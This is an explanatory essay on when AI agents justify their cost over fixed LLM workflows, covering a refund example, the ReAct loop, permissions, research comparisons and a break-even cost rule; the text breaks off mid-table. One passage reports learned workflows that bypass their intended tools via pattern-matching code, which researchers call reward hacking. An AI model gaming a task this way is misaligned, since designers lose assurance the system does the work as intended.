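# When AI agents are worth using instead of fixed workflows: checking, recovery and human approval

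## Workflows, agents and the argument for choosing an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can answer a question or draft a letter on its own, but longer work, such as handling a complaint or repairing a software fault, needs other software to feed it material, pass on what it writes and carry out its tool calls. A tool call is a model's request that a program do something, such as run a command, query a database or send an email. Engineers build this surrounding software in two main ways. In a workflow, also called a fixed pipeline or static workflow, program code sets the order of the steps and the model fills in some of them. In an agent, the model has a goal and some tools, and it chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones.

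Choosing an agent over a fixed workflow needs an argument, because agents tend to cost more, are harder to predict, and don't produce better results by default just because they have more freedom. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built agents and fixed workflows from the same tools for a range of tasks and found the workflows generally cheaper and more accurate.

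Anthropic's engineering article *Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" orchestrate the models and tools, while in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Others use the terms more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison's short commentary on the article, also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, so an agent carries out a workflow. The guide still draws much the same line as Anthropic, since it does not count as agents applications that contain a model but do not use it to control the steps, such as simple chatbots or sentiment classifiers.

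### A refund request

When a customer writes to an online shop asking for her money back, somebody has to read the message, find the order, apply the refund policy, pay the refund and reply.

In a workflow, one model call extracts the order number and the complaint from the message. Ordinary code looks up the order. A second model call compares the complaint with the policy and returns one of three answers: pay, refuse, or pass to a member of staff. The code acts on the answer, and a last model call drafts the letter. If no order matches, the code sends a standard message requesting the number again.

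An agent starts with the message, the policy and, for example, five tools: search the orders, open an order, issue a refund, message the customer, and hand over to staff. Suppose a customer quotes the order number for a kettle but complains about a lamp that she says her sister bought. The workflow has no branch for this, so it finds the kettle order and may well refund it. An agent can search again under the sister's name, find the lamp and ask a question before issuing a refund. It can also disclose the sister's address to someone pretending to be related to her, a risk the workflow avoids because it can only look up the order number in the message. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives a similar reason for using an agent in customer service: people correct what they said earlier, and the system may have to revise a decision it has already made.

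Practitioners have recommended both workflows and agents for this task. Schluntz and Zhang mention refund requests as something a workflow can sort and send to its own process, but later call customer support a natural fit for agents. OpenAI lists refund approval among the decisions that need judgement and so suit an agent. Zhang (2025), in *How We Build Effective Agents*, considered a busy support desk with about $0.10 to spend on each task. That buys roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers price model use. Zhang advised building a workflow for the common scenarios, which captures most of the value. These recommendations are compatible if they concern businesses that differ in how many requests are unusual and how much it is worth to resolve one.

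### The workflow patterns

Anthropic's article describes five patterns of workflow.

- Prompt chaining splits a task into a fixed sequence in which each model call works on the output of the one before, and code can check the result in between. The refund workflow above is mostly a chain.
- Routing uses a first call to classify the input and then sends it to a specialised follow-up. A shop can separate refunds from technical questions this way, or send easy questions to a cheaper model.
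- Parallelization runs several calls at once and lets code combine the results. The calls may take different parts of a job, or they may all do the same job and vote, as when several prompts search one piece of code for security holes.
- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks the task into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and merges what comes back. It suits changes to software where the number of files involved depends on the request.
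- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft and another criticises it, round after round. Literary translation is the article's example.

Schluntz and Zhang also warn against building any of this too early. They write that a single model call with some retrieved documents and a few examples in the prompt is enough for many applications.

### The agent loop

The basic agent design comes from *ReAct* (2022), whose name joins "reason" and "act". It works as a cycle:

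1. The software assembles a context: the instructions, the goal, a description of the tools, and the history of the run so far.
2. The model reads the context, writes down some reasoning, and names an action, usually a tool call.
3. The software carries out the call and collects the result, which is the observation.
4. The software adds the action and the observation to the context and returns to the model.

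The cycle ends when the model answers without calling a tool, when it calls a tool that marks the final output, when an error stops it, or when it reaches a turn limit.

*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the loop in symbols. At step *t*, the context *c*ₜ holds all earlier actions and observations. The model supplies a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. The chosen action *a*ₜ produces an observation *o*ₜ, and the next context is *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). ReAct's novelty was to add the set of all pieces of language *L* to the set of actions *A*, so that the model chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. A piece of reasoning then also counts as an action, but it changes only the model's next context and has no effect on the outside world.

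In the refund case, the history begins with the customer's message. The model looks up the order she quoted, and the observation is an order for a kettle. The context now contains both her complaint about a lamp and the record of a kettle, so the model is likely to search again, even though no programmer wrote "if the product does not match, search by surname". The result of that search also joins the history. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives a similar example with expense claims. A company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, and the agent, which has no record of the limit, may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again.

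This design has a running cost because the agent makes a model call at every step, as *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) notes. It also makes the agent dependent on its observations. Schluntz and Zhang call tool results the "ground truth" by which an agent assesses its progress. Zhang gives the example of an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. It has no information between screenshots, so after it clicks, it can't tell whether the click did anything until it sees the next one. An observation that is wrong, or that looks like success when the action failed, goes into the agent's context like any other.

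### Hard cases

Workflows can loop too, so a loop alone doesn't make a system an agent, although several definitions use it as the only test. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), does not count a system without the loop as an agent. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026), however, describes software that executes a process people have drawn as a diagram. In one example, an arrow runs from a decision back to the start, so that a rejected report goes through the process again. This is still a workflow, because a person drew the arrow before the run began. A refund workflow that tries a failed database lookup three times is also still a workflow, because the model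 doesn't decide what happens after the failure.

A workflow can also contain an agent. In the framework of Kumar and colleagues, each part of a task is a slot with declared inputs and outputs, and the designer can fill the slot with ordinary code, a single model call, a ReAct agent, or code that a model writes during the task. The shop could hand only the search for the order to an agent, give it only the search tools, and take back control once it returns an order. An agent can also start a workflow. In the system of Morris and colleagues, agents choose a diagram that people have already approved, set its parameters and launch it, and the software does the rest. It therefore makes more sense to ask who controls each part of the work than to classify whole products as workflows or agents.

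A system can start as an agent and then continue as a fixed workflow. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced that its coding agent could write a script that runs tens to hundreds of other agents. The product's documentation says this differs from ordinary agent work in "who holds the plan". While Claude writes the script, it acts as an agent and decides what should happen. Once the script runs, its code controls the loops and branches. Anthropic blocks the script from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, so that a relaunch repeats the same calls. A user can save the script as a command and run it again later. In that later run, no model chooses the order of the steps, although many of the steps are themselves agents.

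A system whose steps are all written in a model's prompt is still an agent, because the model can depart from them. *FlowAgent* (2025) separates systems in which a program enforces the procedure from systems in which a single model receives the procedure in its prompt and manages everything itself. For example, a shop could write "find the order, check the policy, then pay" in code or in a prompt. Code would prevent the payment from coming before the check, but a model given the same steps in a prompt could pay first.

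Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, treat the distinction as one of degree, using a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels above, in order, the model picks a branch, picks a tool and its inputs, controls whether the program continues, and writes and runs new code. On this scale routing already gives the model a little control, and the evaluator-optimizer pattern comes close to the fourth level, since the model's verdict can end the loop. They are right that no sharp boundary exists, but for choosing a design it is usually enough to ask whether the programmer can list, before the run, the sequences of actions that the system might take. The programmer can do this for a system that drafts and criticises up to a fixed number of rounds, but for an agent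 with a search tool and a refund tool the list is too long to be useful.

### Who decides, and what the system may do

A system's architecture, which determines who chooses the next step, is independent of its permissions, which determine what it may do without human approval. The refund workflow could pay out thousands of dollars overnight with nobody watching. An agent in the same shop could have permission only to read orders and draft a recommendation, leaving a clerk to make the payment. The workflow could then do far more damage, even though the agent has more freedom in how it works.

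*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses an example from finance to distinguish an agent's role and abilities from what it is allowed to do. A general-purpose model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to compose a valid order to a broker. Its role does not prevent this, and its ability does not give it permission, so a separate system has to enforce the rule against placing orders.

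Commercial products also separate how the work is organised from what the model is permitted to do. In Claude Code, asking for a dynamic workflow changes how the model organises the work, but every tool call still goes through the same permission checks. Users can set a general permission mode and add rules on top, and a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, including the one that skips approvals. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a new default for most paid plans, which kept the same agent loop but had a classifier review actions that a user would otherwise have had to approve.

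Scales of autonomy often blur this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks systems by the role left to the user, who at the lowest level operates the system and makes the plans. This measures human involvement and reveals little about the underlying code. Mitchell and colleagues put any model that writes and runs its own code at the top of their scale, where the system is in control. Yet in some permission modes, a Claude Code user can read the script and reject it before it runs. Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents because complete freedom to write and execute code could override human control, which is mainly an objection to the permissions an agent is given.

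### Five premises

The argument for giving a task to an agent needs five premises:

1. Nobody can list the steps in advance.
2. The gain in success repays the added cost.
3. The system, or someone watching it, can notice errors during the run.
4. The system or its operator can put right the errors they notice.
5. An approval that works holds back any action that nobody could put right afterwards.

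The closest precedent is Zhang's checklist, which covers how ambiguous the task is, how much it is worth, whether the model has the critical abilities, and how serious and how hard to discover its errors would be. Zhang counts recovery from errors among the abilities a coding agent needs. For mistakes that are both serious and hard to detect, Zhang suggests read-only access or more human oversight, but concedes that both reduce the autonomy that made the agent attractive. Noticing, repairing and preventing a mistake should be separate premises because each can fail while the others hold. If the shop's agent writes the wrong amount in a letter, it may notice at once and send a correction. If it refunds a stranger's card, the error may show up in the accounts the next morning, after the money has gone.

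The refund request raises doubts about all five. Most requests follow the usual course, and only a minority, such as gifts, split deliveries or muddled order numbers, need steps that can't be fixed in advance. But the extra cost applies to every request that goes to the agent. Some errors are easy to detect, such as a refund larger than the price, which the payment system rejects. If the agent misreads the policy, however, the payment still goes through and the observation shows success. The shop may be able to cancel a pending refund, but it cannot recall an email. Having a clerk confirm large refunds is a safeguard only if the clerk reads them. That isn't safe to assume, since by Anthropic's figures Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

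The only reasons to choose an agent over a workflow are that the steps cannot be fixed in advance and that the agent succeeds more often. Noticing errors, repairing them and getting human approval matter for any automated system that acts on the world, since a workflow that misreads the policy also pays the wrong refund. A workflow is easier to test before release. The one described above has four routes (no matching order, pay, refuse, pass to staff), and the shop can test each one. An agent that makes ten calls, each to one of five tools, has 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) possible sequences of calls, even ignoring the different amounts, names and messages in each call. Most of these sequences would never occur, and the shop can still test each tool separately and build a limit into the refund tool, but it cannot test every combination.

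Testing a workflow in advance has limits too. The list of routes covers kinds of action but not their content, so a model that misreads a message can still send the case down the wrong route, even if that route was well tested. Morris and colleagues plan machine-checked proofs only for diagrams without loops, and they treat whatever an AI step returns as an assumption, which the software records and can check during the run. Their early prototype, which lacked the proof checking, completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs at three clinical sites over a year, and the failures they observed came from connections to outside systems. A completed run may still have produced the wrong result, but the figure suggests that a fixed diagram can keep working through a good deal of ordinary use.

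The more a mistake costs, the more weight the premises about errors should carry. If an agent wrongly pays one refund request in 200, never recovers the money, and the average wrong refund is $15, the loss is 7.5 cents per request. That is a little under the ten cents that Zhang's support desk can spend on each task, and a shop might accept it in return for happier customers. If the average is $1,500, the loss is $7.50 per request, and no plausible saving on staff time will cover it unless someone catches most of the errors before the money leaves. OpenAI's guide accordingly rates tools by whether they only read or also write, whether their effects are reversible, what account permissions they need and how much money is involved. It names large refunds as a case for human oversight. An agent that only searches documents for a reader who will check the answer anyway can do without most of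 these safeguards.

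## Whether the steps can be written down in advance

The first premise, that nobody can list the steps in advance, holds when a task's path is unpredictable. A path is predictable if a programmer can list, before the system runs, the steps and branches that cover nearly all the cases it will handle. The list may be long and may contain loops, but in almost every case it must include a route to the right result, and the program must be able to select that route. For example, a refund workflow can't use its branch for gifts if the code can't detect that the lamp was a gift.

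A shop can measure how complete its list is by writing the routes from one batch of old requests, then counting how many requests in a fresh batch fit none of them. If 300 randomly chosen requests all fit, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 fall outside the list. (If 1% of requests fell outside it, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) How complete the list must be depends on what happens to requests that fit no route. If the code recognises them and passes them to staff, a list that covers 90% of requests may be good enough.

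A hard task can still have a predictable order of steps. Calculating someone's US federal income tax is difficult, but the forms fix the order. When Kumar and colleagues tested this task, a fixed workflow got half the cases right and an agent with the same tools got 15%. Tracing a lost parcel involves easy steps, such as reading a tracking page or phoning a depot, but whom to ask next depends on each answer. A task's complexity is therefore a poor reason to choose an agent, unless the complexity lies in the order of the steps.

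### Nineteen tasks built both ways

The income tax task was one of 19 in that comparison. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, spent about six weeks building systems for the tasks, which also covered airline baggage fees, meeting schedules, murder mysteries, patient records and retail customer service. For each task they wrote a set of tools, some in ordinary code and some as narrow model calls. The fixed workflow was a Python program that called these tools in an order its author had chosen and tuned on practice cases. The agent used the same tools in a ReAct loop. The comparison also included a single model call with the agent's prompt but no tools, and single calls with better prompts written by hand. Every system ran on DeepSeek-V3.1.

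The table gives the share of correct results, averaged over all tasks and for seven of them, with the cost in the last row.

| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct agent | Plain call | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Questions on financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Patient records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
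| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic from tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average cost per 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 | $0.46 |

The workflow beat the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks, at less than half the average cost. The agent did better on the other seven, but its lead was only one percentage point on medical formulas and on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. A single prompt beat both designs on the penguin questions and on recognising geometric shapes, so those two tasks didn't need an agent. Dates, table arithmetic and retail service were the only tasks where the agent led the workflow by more than a point and no single prompt did better.

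Retail service most resembles the refund request. The test had 54 conversations, so scores of 0.56 and 0.52 mean that the agent got about 30 right and the workflow about 28, a gap that chance could easily produce. Kumar and colleagues also tried a design in which the model plans all its tool calls for each case before any tool runs, and it scored 0.15 on retail service. Nobody can plan a whole conversation with a customer before hearing the answers, but a program with branches, which used a model call to choose between several versions of the workflow, did nearly as well as the agent. A programmer may be able to list what customers generally need without being able to predict what a particular customer will need.

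The hand-written prompts matched the agent's average at just over a quarter of its cost. Knowing the steps helped even when nobody turned them into code. Much of the prompts' advantage over the plain call came from instructions that suggested a procedure, and without those instructions their average fell to 0.50.

The comparison favours workflows in several ways. People tuned the workflows on practice cases, whereas the agent ran on a default prompt generated from the task description. The agent's tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning. Kumar and colleagues accept that tuning by hand could reduce these errors, though they found it slow and expensive. A stronger model might also make fewer of them. Most of the tasks also supply all the information at the start, and nothing changes while the system works, so an agent's ability to react to what it finds has little value.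 The results are good evidence about such tasks when someone has weeks to write the steps, but much weaker evidence about work in a changing environment.

### A portal, invoices, searches and old texts

Studies of single jobs help show what kind of unpredictability matters. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) automated a breast specialist's chore of logging in to a laboratory's web portal, finding each patient, and downloading mammography and ultrasound reports. One version was a script with no language model. The other was an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model, to read each page and choose where to click. Both versions processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

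The script correctly downloaded or skipped a document in 98.90% of cases, and the agent in 96.49%. The script fetched all 142 required reports and five wrong documents. The agent missed five of the required reports and fetched eleven wrong documents. The agent took 207 seconds per patient and cost $0.187 per report, compared with 16 seconds and $0.030 for the script.

The portal labelled examinations inconsistently and delivered reports in several formats, so the script had to try four ways of extracting a file, in order, until one worked. A programmer could list these irregularities after studying the site. When the script fetched wrong documents, Schulz and colleagues traced most of the errors to a rule for choosing a frame on the page and corrected it. They have not explained why the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second. The portal's layout did not change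 during the study, so they could not test the main argument for using an agent here, that it might cope with a redesigned page that would break the script.

*Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, a World Economic Forum article by Teo, describes a test carried out with a large company on 44 supplier invoices containing errors. The test compared several agents running in a fixed order with a design in which a supervising model checked each output and could send the work back for another attempt. The supervised design took more time and computation but resolved the same invoices. However, the errors were clearly defined, and Teo accepts that a second attempt may be decisive on the ambiguous cases that staff find hardest.

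At the same company, one regional division processes 97% of invoices without a person, while another processes only 67%. The obstacles include suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that the existing systems can't handle. A list of steps that covers nearly every case in one division may therefore miss a third of the cases in another, which is a reason to measure predictability locally.

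The results for document search are more mixed. Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant documents and passes them to a model that writes the answer. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed sequence of stages with an agent. In the fixed version, code decided whether a question needed a search, a model rewrote the question, and a small ranking model reordered the results. The agent could decide whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again.

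In narrow fields the agent was slightly better at deciding whether to search. Its F1 score, which runs to 100 and penalises both needless and missed searches, was 98.8 compared with 95.7 on finance questions, and 99.8 compared with 96.6 on a forum about English grammar. It did worse on factual claims to be checked against Wikipedia, scoring 64.6 compared with 87.9. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of that field, because the agent struggled to tell which requests belonged there.

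The agent was also better at rewording questions. On a 100-point measure of how near the top the relevant documents appear, it averaged 55.6 against the fixed version's 52.8. Most of that gain came from general questions on any subject, where it scored 51.7 against 43.9. The fixed version always rewrote a question in the same way, while the agent could vary its approach. The fixed version was better at sorting the results, scoring 49.5 against 43.9. The agent could search again if the first results were poor, but it did so only 10% of the time, and then about half the documents were the same as before. Overall, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the fixed version and took 1.5 times as long. These results favour a mixture in which the designer fixes the order of the stages, which hardly varies, and the model chooses the wording of the query.

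*When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) reports a case where an agent did better than a single model call. The task was to match classical texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan, segment by segment, with existing English translations. On 452 short texts, the single call recovered 93.4% of the human editors' pairings and the agent 93.9%, a difference that could be chance. On ten long Buddhist discourses, taken from the web with the translator's notes still in them, the single call recovered 71% and the agent 84%. Most of that gap came from the three longest discourses.

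When Metzger cut the same discourses into chunks of about 850 words, both methods reached 93%. This comparison favors the single call, because Metzger set the boundaries of each English chunk using the editors' own pairings, which a real user would not have. Still, it suggests that much of the agent's advantage came from handling long, cluttered input, which a fixed workflow might also do if it could find the boundaries.

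For 15 of the 452 short texts, the single call returned a structurally faulty answer, usually because it had changed a quotation mark or an accent while copying out the English. The agent returned no faulty answers. In 445 sessions, it wrote code to extract the English from the supplied text instead of retyping it. Its advantage came from using the same method nearly every time, so a programmer who has seen that method can build it into a workflow. For all 452 texts, the agent's usage cost about $2.03 at list prices, compared with $1.16 for the single calls.

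### What practitioners build

Companies that deploy these systems mostly fix the steps in advance. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with systems in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 practitioners, whose answers covered 86 such systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a predefined workflow. In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints, and that team ran it in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

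One of the teams automates getting an insurer's approval for medical treatment. Its system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom in how it carries out each stage, but it can't change the stages. Like several other teams, this one adapted an existing business process. When staff already follow a procedure, much of the list of steps is already written.

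The popularity of workflows doesn't prove that the tasks had predictable steps. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they knowingly give up some capability to keep their systems reliable and easy to control. A company may fix the steps for the cases it understands and leave the rest to its staff. Among surveyed practitioners who had compared alternatives, 83% preferred their agents to other software or to people doing the work. Pan and colleagues count fixed workflows as agents, so this figure doesn't show that practitioners prefer agents to fixed workflows.

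The sample is also limited. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies couldn't take part because of their policies. The interviews and survey ran from April to November 2025, so the answers reflect what teams trusted that year's models to do.

### Whether stronger models make the structure obsolete

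Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, and hand-built structure may only make up for a weak model. *DCAS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, raises the objection that the complexity of the scaffold (the code, tools and instructions around a model) matters less as models become more capable. If this is right, builders will eventually have to discard workflows that beat agents today.

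Software repair is the best historical case for this view. In 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the job needed an agent at all. Their system followed a fixed path:

1. A model reads the bug report and the project's folder tree and names suspicious files. A separate search by similarity of meaning adds more.
2. The model narrows these down to classes and functions, and then to places to edit.
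3. It writes several candidate repairs.
4. It writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the software runs them on the original code to select one.
5. The software uses that test and the project's existing tests to rank the repairs, and submits the best.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source Python projects, this system solved 96, or 32%, at about $0.70 each. No open-source agent did better at the time, and OpenAI used the system to show how well its GPT-4o and o1 models could code.

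Xia and colleagues argued for avoiding agents because models misused complicated tools, lost their way over 30 or 40 turns, and failed to discard misleading information, so one wrong step caused errors in later ones. These weaknesses of 2024 models do not imply that software repair has a predictable path, and better models could overcome them without any change in the task.

The models did improve. A program called mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a loop and very little else, has since scored about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, another selection from the same benchmark. Both *DCAS* and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, report this score. The 32% and 74% scores come from different problems and different models, so the gap can't be credited to the loop, and most of it probably reflects better models. The 74% score still shows that a model can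 repair software well without a fixed path.

Agents now dominate coding. *DCAS* treats Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as the frontier, and all three let the model decide what to read, change and run. Agents suit this work because what a programmer reads next depends on what the last file contained or which test failed. *Agentless* follows a fixed path that fitted the bug reports SWE-bench Lite concentrates on, but it would fit requests for new features or a reorganised code base less well. Software also has tests that an agent can run to check whether a change worked, while few refund departments have an equivalent.

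Even among agents, the structure around the model (the scaffold) still matters. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all ran on GPT-4o. The best solved 147 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, but the five together solved 184, so GPT-4o could solve at least 37 problems that the best agent missed. Part of that difference may be luck, since an agent can solve a somewhat different set of problems each time it runs. *Harness Engineering* hypothesizes that success rises with the complexity of the scaffold and then levels off, but leaves this for others to test.

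Simpler systems can work better for routine tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports on seven agent scaffolds given one well-specified software task. Two small scaffolds cost between five and 28 times less than the general-purpose assistants and failed less often. This is evidence against paying for flexibility that a repeated task doesn't use, but it doesn't show that fixed steps are better, because all seven scaffolds were agents.

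A recent industrial case separates the effect on accuracy from the effect on cost. Digibee's software connects business systems, such as a shop's orders and its accounts, through pipelines written in the company's own language. The company had an agent that wrote each pipeline whole, then tested and repaired it. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) describes the fixed sequence that replaced this agent. A strong model plans the pipeline's outline, ordinary code corrects its form, a small model fills in each step separately, and the software sends each error back to the step that caused it. The agent and the fixed sequence used the same two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

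In late October 2026 the fixed sequence produced working pipelines 98.4% of the time on one set of 21 cases, compared with 78.6% for the agent. On another set of 14, both succeeded 92.9% of the time. The fixed sequence cost 49.3% less per case. By mid-November, after further work on the agent, both builders succeeded nearly every time on these cases, and Chaves and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. On 32 cases that neither team had used in development, any difference in success depended on the measure used. But the fixed sequence's saving on the original cases had grown to 74.2%, partly because the agent had become more expensive. The October gap calls for some caution because Chaves and colleagues had worked on both builders and drew up the scoring rules. The company has since adopted the fixed sequence.

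The models were the same in both rounds, so the agent caught up through ordinary engineering. Its improvement still fits the objection, because the fixed sequence lost its lead in accuracy. The fixed sequence's cost advantage is harder to remove, because an agent has to decide at every step what a workflow's author decided once. Stronger models weaken the case for structure that only prevents model errors, but a known path is still worth writing down. A shop gains nothing by paying a model to work out again, for every request, that it should look up the order before paying the customer.

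### Turning an agent's method into fixed code

A programmer who cannot write the steps in advance may be able to write them after a model has explored the task on sample cases. In this third option, the designer or another model turns the method that worked into a program. Later cases run through the program, so most of the exploration happens only once.

Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on eight of their tasks. In the first, called code distillation, a strong coding model receives example cases, descriptions of the available tools and records of successful runs, and writes several candidate programs. The software tests these on the training cases and returns the failures to the model for another round. The program may decline a case, which then goes to an ordinary model call. The second method starts from a complete workflow, which a model can compose from the tools alone.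 A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then edits the workflow's code based on where it failed, and the software keeps an edit only if the results improve.

The hand-built workflows averaged 0.55 on these eight tasks, and the ReAct agent averaged 0.44. Code distillation raised the average to 0.67. Workflows composed from the hand-made tools and then edited averaged 0.69. They cost $0.37 per 100 cases, compared with $0.49 for the hand-built workflows and $1.15 for the agent.

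The tools can also come from exploration. The software takes the reasoning from recorded runs, labels each piece with the kind of action it performs, merges similar labels and turns the five most common into new tools. With these tools, the ReAct agent's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54, but its cost rose to $11.17 per 100 cases. One task, checking whether basketball trades and contracts break the league's rules, cost $68.40. A fixed workflow using learned tools cut the cost of that task to $1.44 and scored an average of 0.76 across all eight tasks.

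These averages make the method look better than it is. For the edited workflows, Kumar and colleagues report the score from whichever round did best on the evaluation cases, so the scores partly reflect luck. Also, on three of the tasks, the learning methods avoided the language model altogether by writing Python programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, that used pattern matching to extract facts from the text and then searched for an answer. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking" because the programs bypass the tools the designer meant them to use, although most still worked on new cases.

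On three tasks (meeting schedules, trip planning and the basketball rules), some learned workflows made no model calls and so cost nothing to run. On the remaining five tasks, the hand-built workflows average 0.64, while the edited workflows average 0.70 with hand-made tools and 0.67 with learned ones. The edited workflows still do better, but by much less than across all eight tasks. The shortcut works well and cheaply for a company that only wants correct schedules, but it becomes a liability if customers start to write requests that don't match the patterns.

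Somebody also has to be able to read the resulting program. In *DataFlow-Harness*, He, Wong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code build data-processing pipelines as diagrams that people can inspect and edit. The agent adds or connects one component at a time, and the software rejects any change that creates a loop or joins components whose data don't match. Over 120 runs on 12 tasks, 93.3% of the pipelines worked, compared with 94.2% when the agent could read the platform's code and wrote ordinary scripts. Building a pipeline cost $0.26 on average, compared with $0.46 for a script. Without instructions on how to assemble the components, only 83.3% of the pipelines worked. The automatic checks cover the pipeline's form but can't establish whether it does what the user wanted, so a person still has reason to look at the diagram.

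Code made this way covers only the kinds of case the model explored. Kumar and colleagues instruct their program to decline a case when in doubt, because the system can pass a declined case along but cannot recover from a confident wrong answer. Any team that puts fixed code in front of an agent must also choose between declining doubtful cases and risking wrong answers.

### Dividing the refund requests

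The shop can use both designs. Code can handle a standard request, in which the order exists, the product in the complaint matches the one in the order, and the message comes from the buyer's address. An agent can handle the rest, and once it has found the right order, the code applies the refund policy as usual.

The checks that send a request to the agent need as much care as the agent itself. A workflow that hands over only when it finds no order would try to handle the lamp request itself, because the kettle's order number is genuine, so it also has to compare the products. That comparison will sometimes send a simple case to the agent, for instance when a customer writes "light" and the order says "lamp". This costs a few cents and does little harm, so it is a better mistake to make than failing to hand over an odd case.

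The shop can change which requests go to the agent as it learns more. Suppose it finds from three months of records that the agent has handled hundreds of gift requests, nearly always by searching under the giver's surname and then asking for the date of purchase. A programmer can turn those steps into a new branch of the workflow, test it on old requests and stop sending gift requests to the agent. A new product line or delivery company may later lead to requests that no branch covers, and the agent can handle these until a pattern appears. Some requests will never follow a pattern, such as one about a parcel that two neighbours each returned in part, so the steps for handling them can't be written down in advance.

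## What an agent must gain to repay its cost

Even when nobody can list the steps in advance, an agent may not be worth its cost. The shop could leave odd refund requests to its staff, or let a workflow get some of them wrong and accept the complaints. The second premise holds only if the agent succeeds more often than the alternative and those extra successes are worth more than the extra expense.

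### The break-even rule

Suppose a design costs *c* dollars per case, succeeds with probability *p*, and loses its owner *L* dollars each time it fails. The expected total cost of a case is *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*. A second design beats the first when its total is lower:

*c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*L* < *c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*L*

Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*₂ − *c*₁

If the second design succeeds more often, it pays for itself once *L* exceeds (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁). If it costs more and succeeds less often, no value of *L* justifies it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) score language models on the same trade-off in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They call *L* the price of error and add a price for each second of delay and another for each case the system declines to answer.

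In Kumar and colleagues' retail customer-service task, the agent succeeded in 56% of conversations at $7.03 per 100 conversations, and the workflow succeeded in 52% at $4.75. The agent costs 2.28 cents more per conversation and succeeds four percentage points more often, so it pays only if a failure costs more than $0.0228 / 0.04, or about $0.57. Most shops lose more than that on a badly handled complaint. But the test was so small that chance could move the gap in success by almost 20 points either way. If the agent's true lead were 23 points, the break-even loss would be about 10 cents. If the agent actually succeeded less often than the workflow, it would not be worth its extra cost however expensive a failure was.

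The same sum works for the other six tasks on which the agent beat the workflow. Costs in the table are per 100 cases.

| Task | Workflow | Agent | Break-even loss per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 at $0.21 | 0.72 at $0.54 | $0.04 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 at $0.28 | 0.93 at $0.99 | $0.08 |
| Arithmetic from tables | 0.90 at $0.07 | 0.97 at $0.69 | $0.09 |
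| Sentences about sport | 0.87 at $0.13 | 0.88 at $0.29 | $0.16 |
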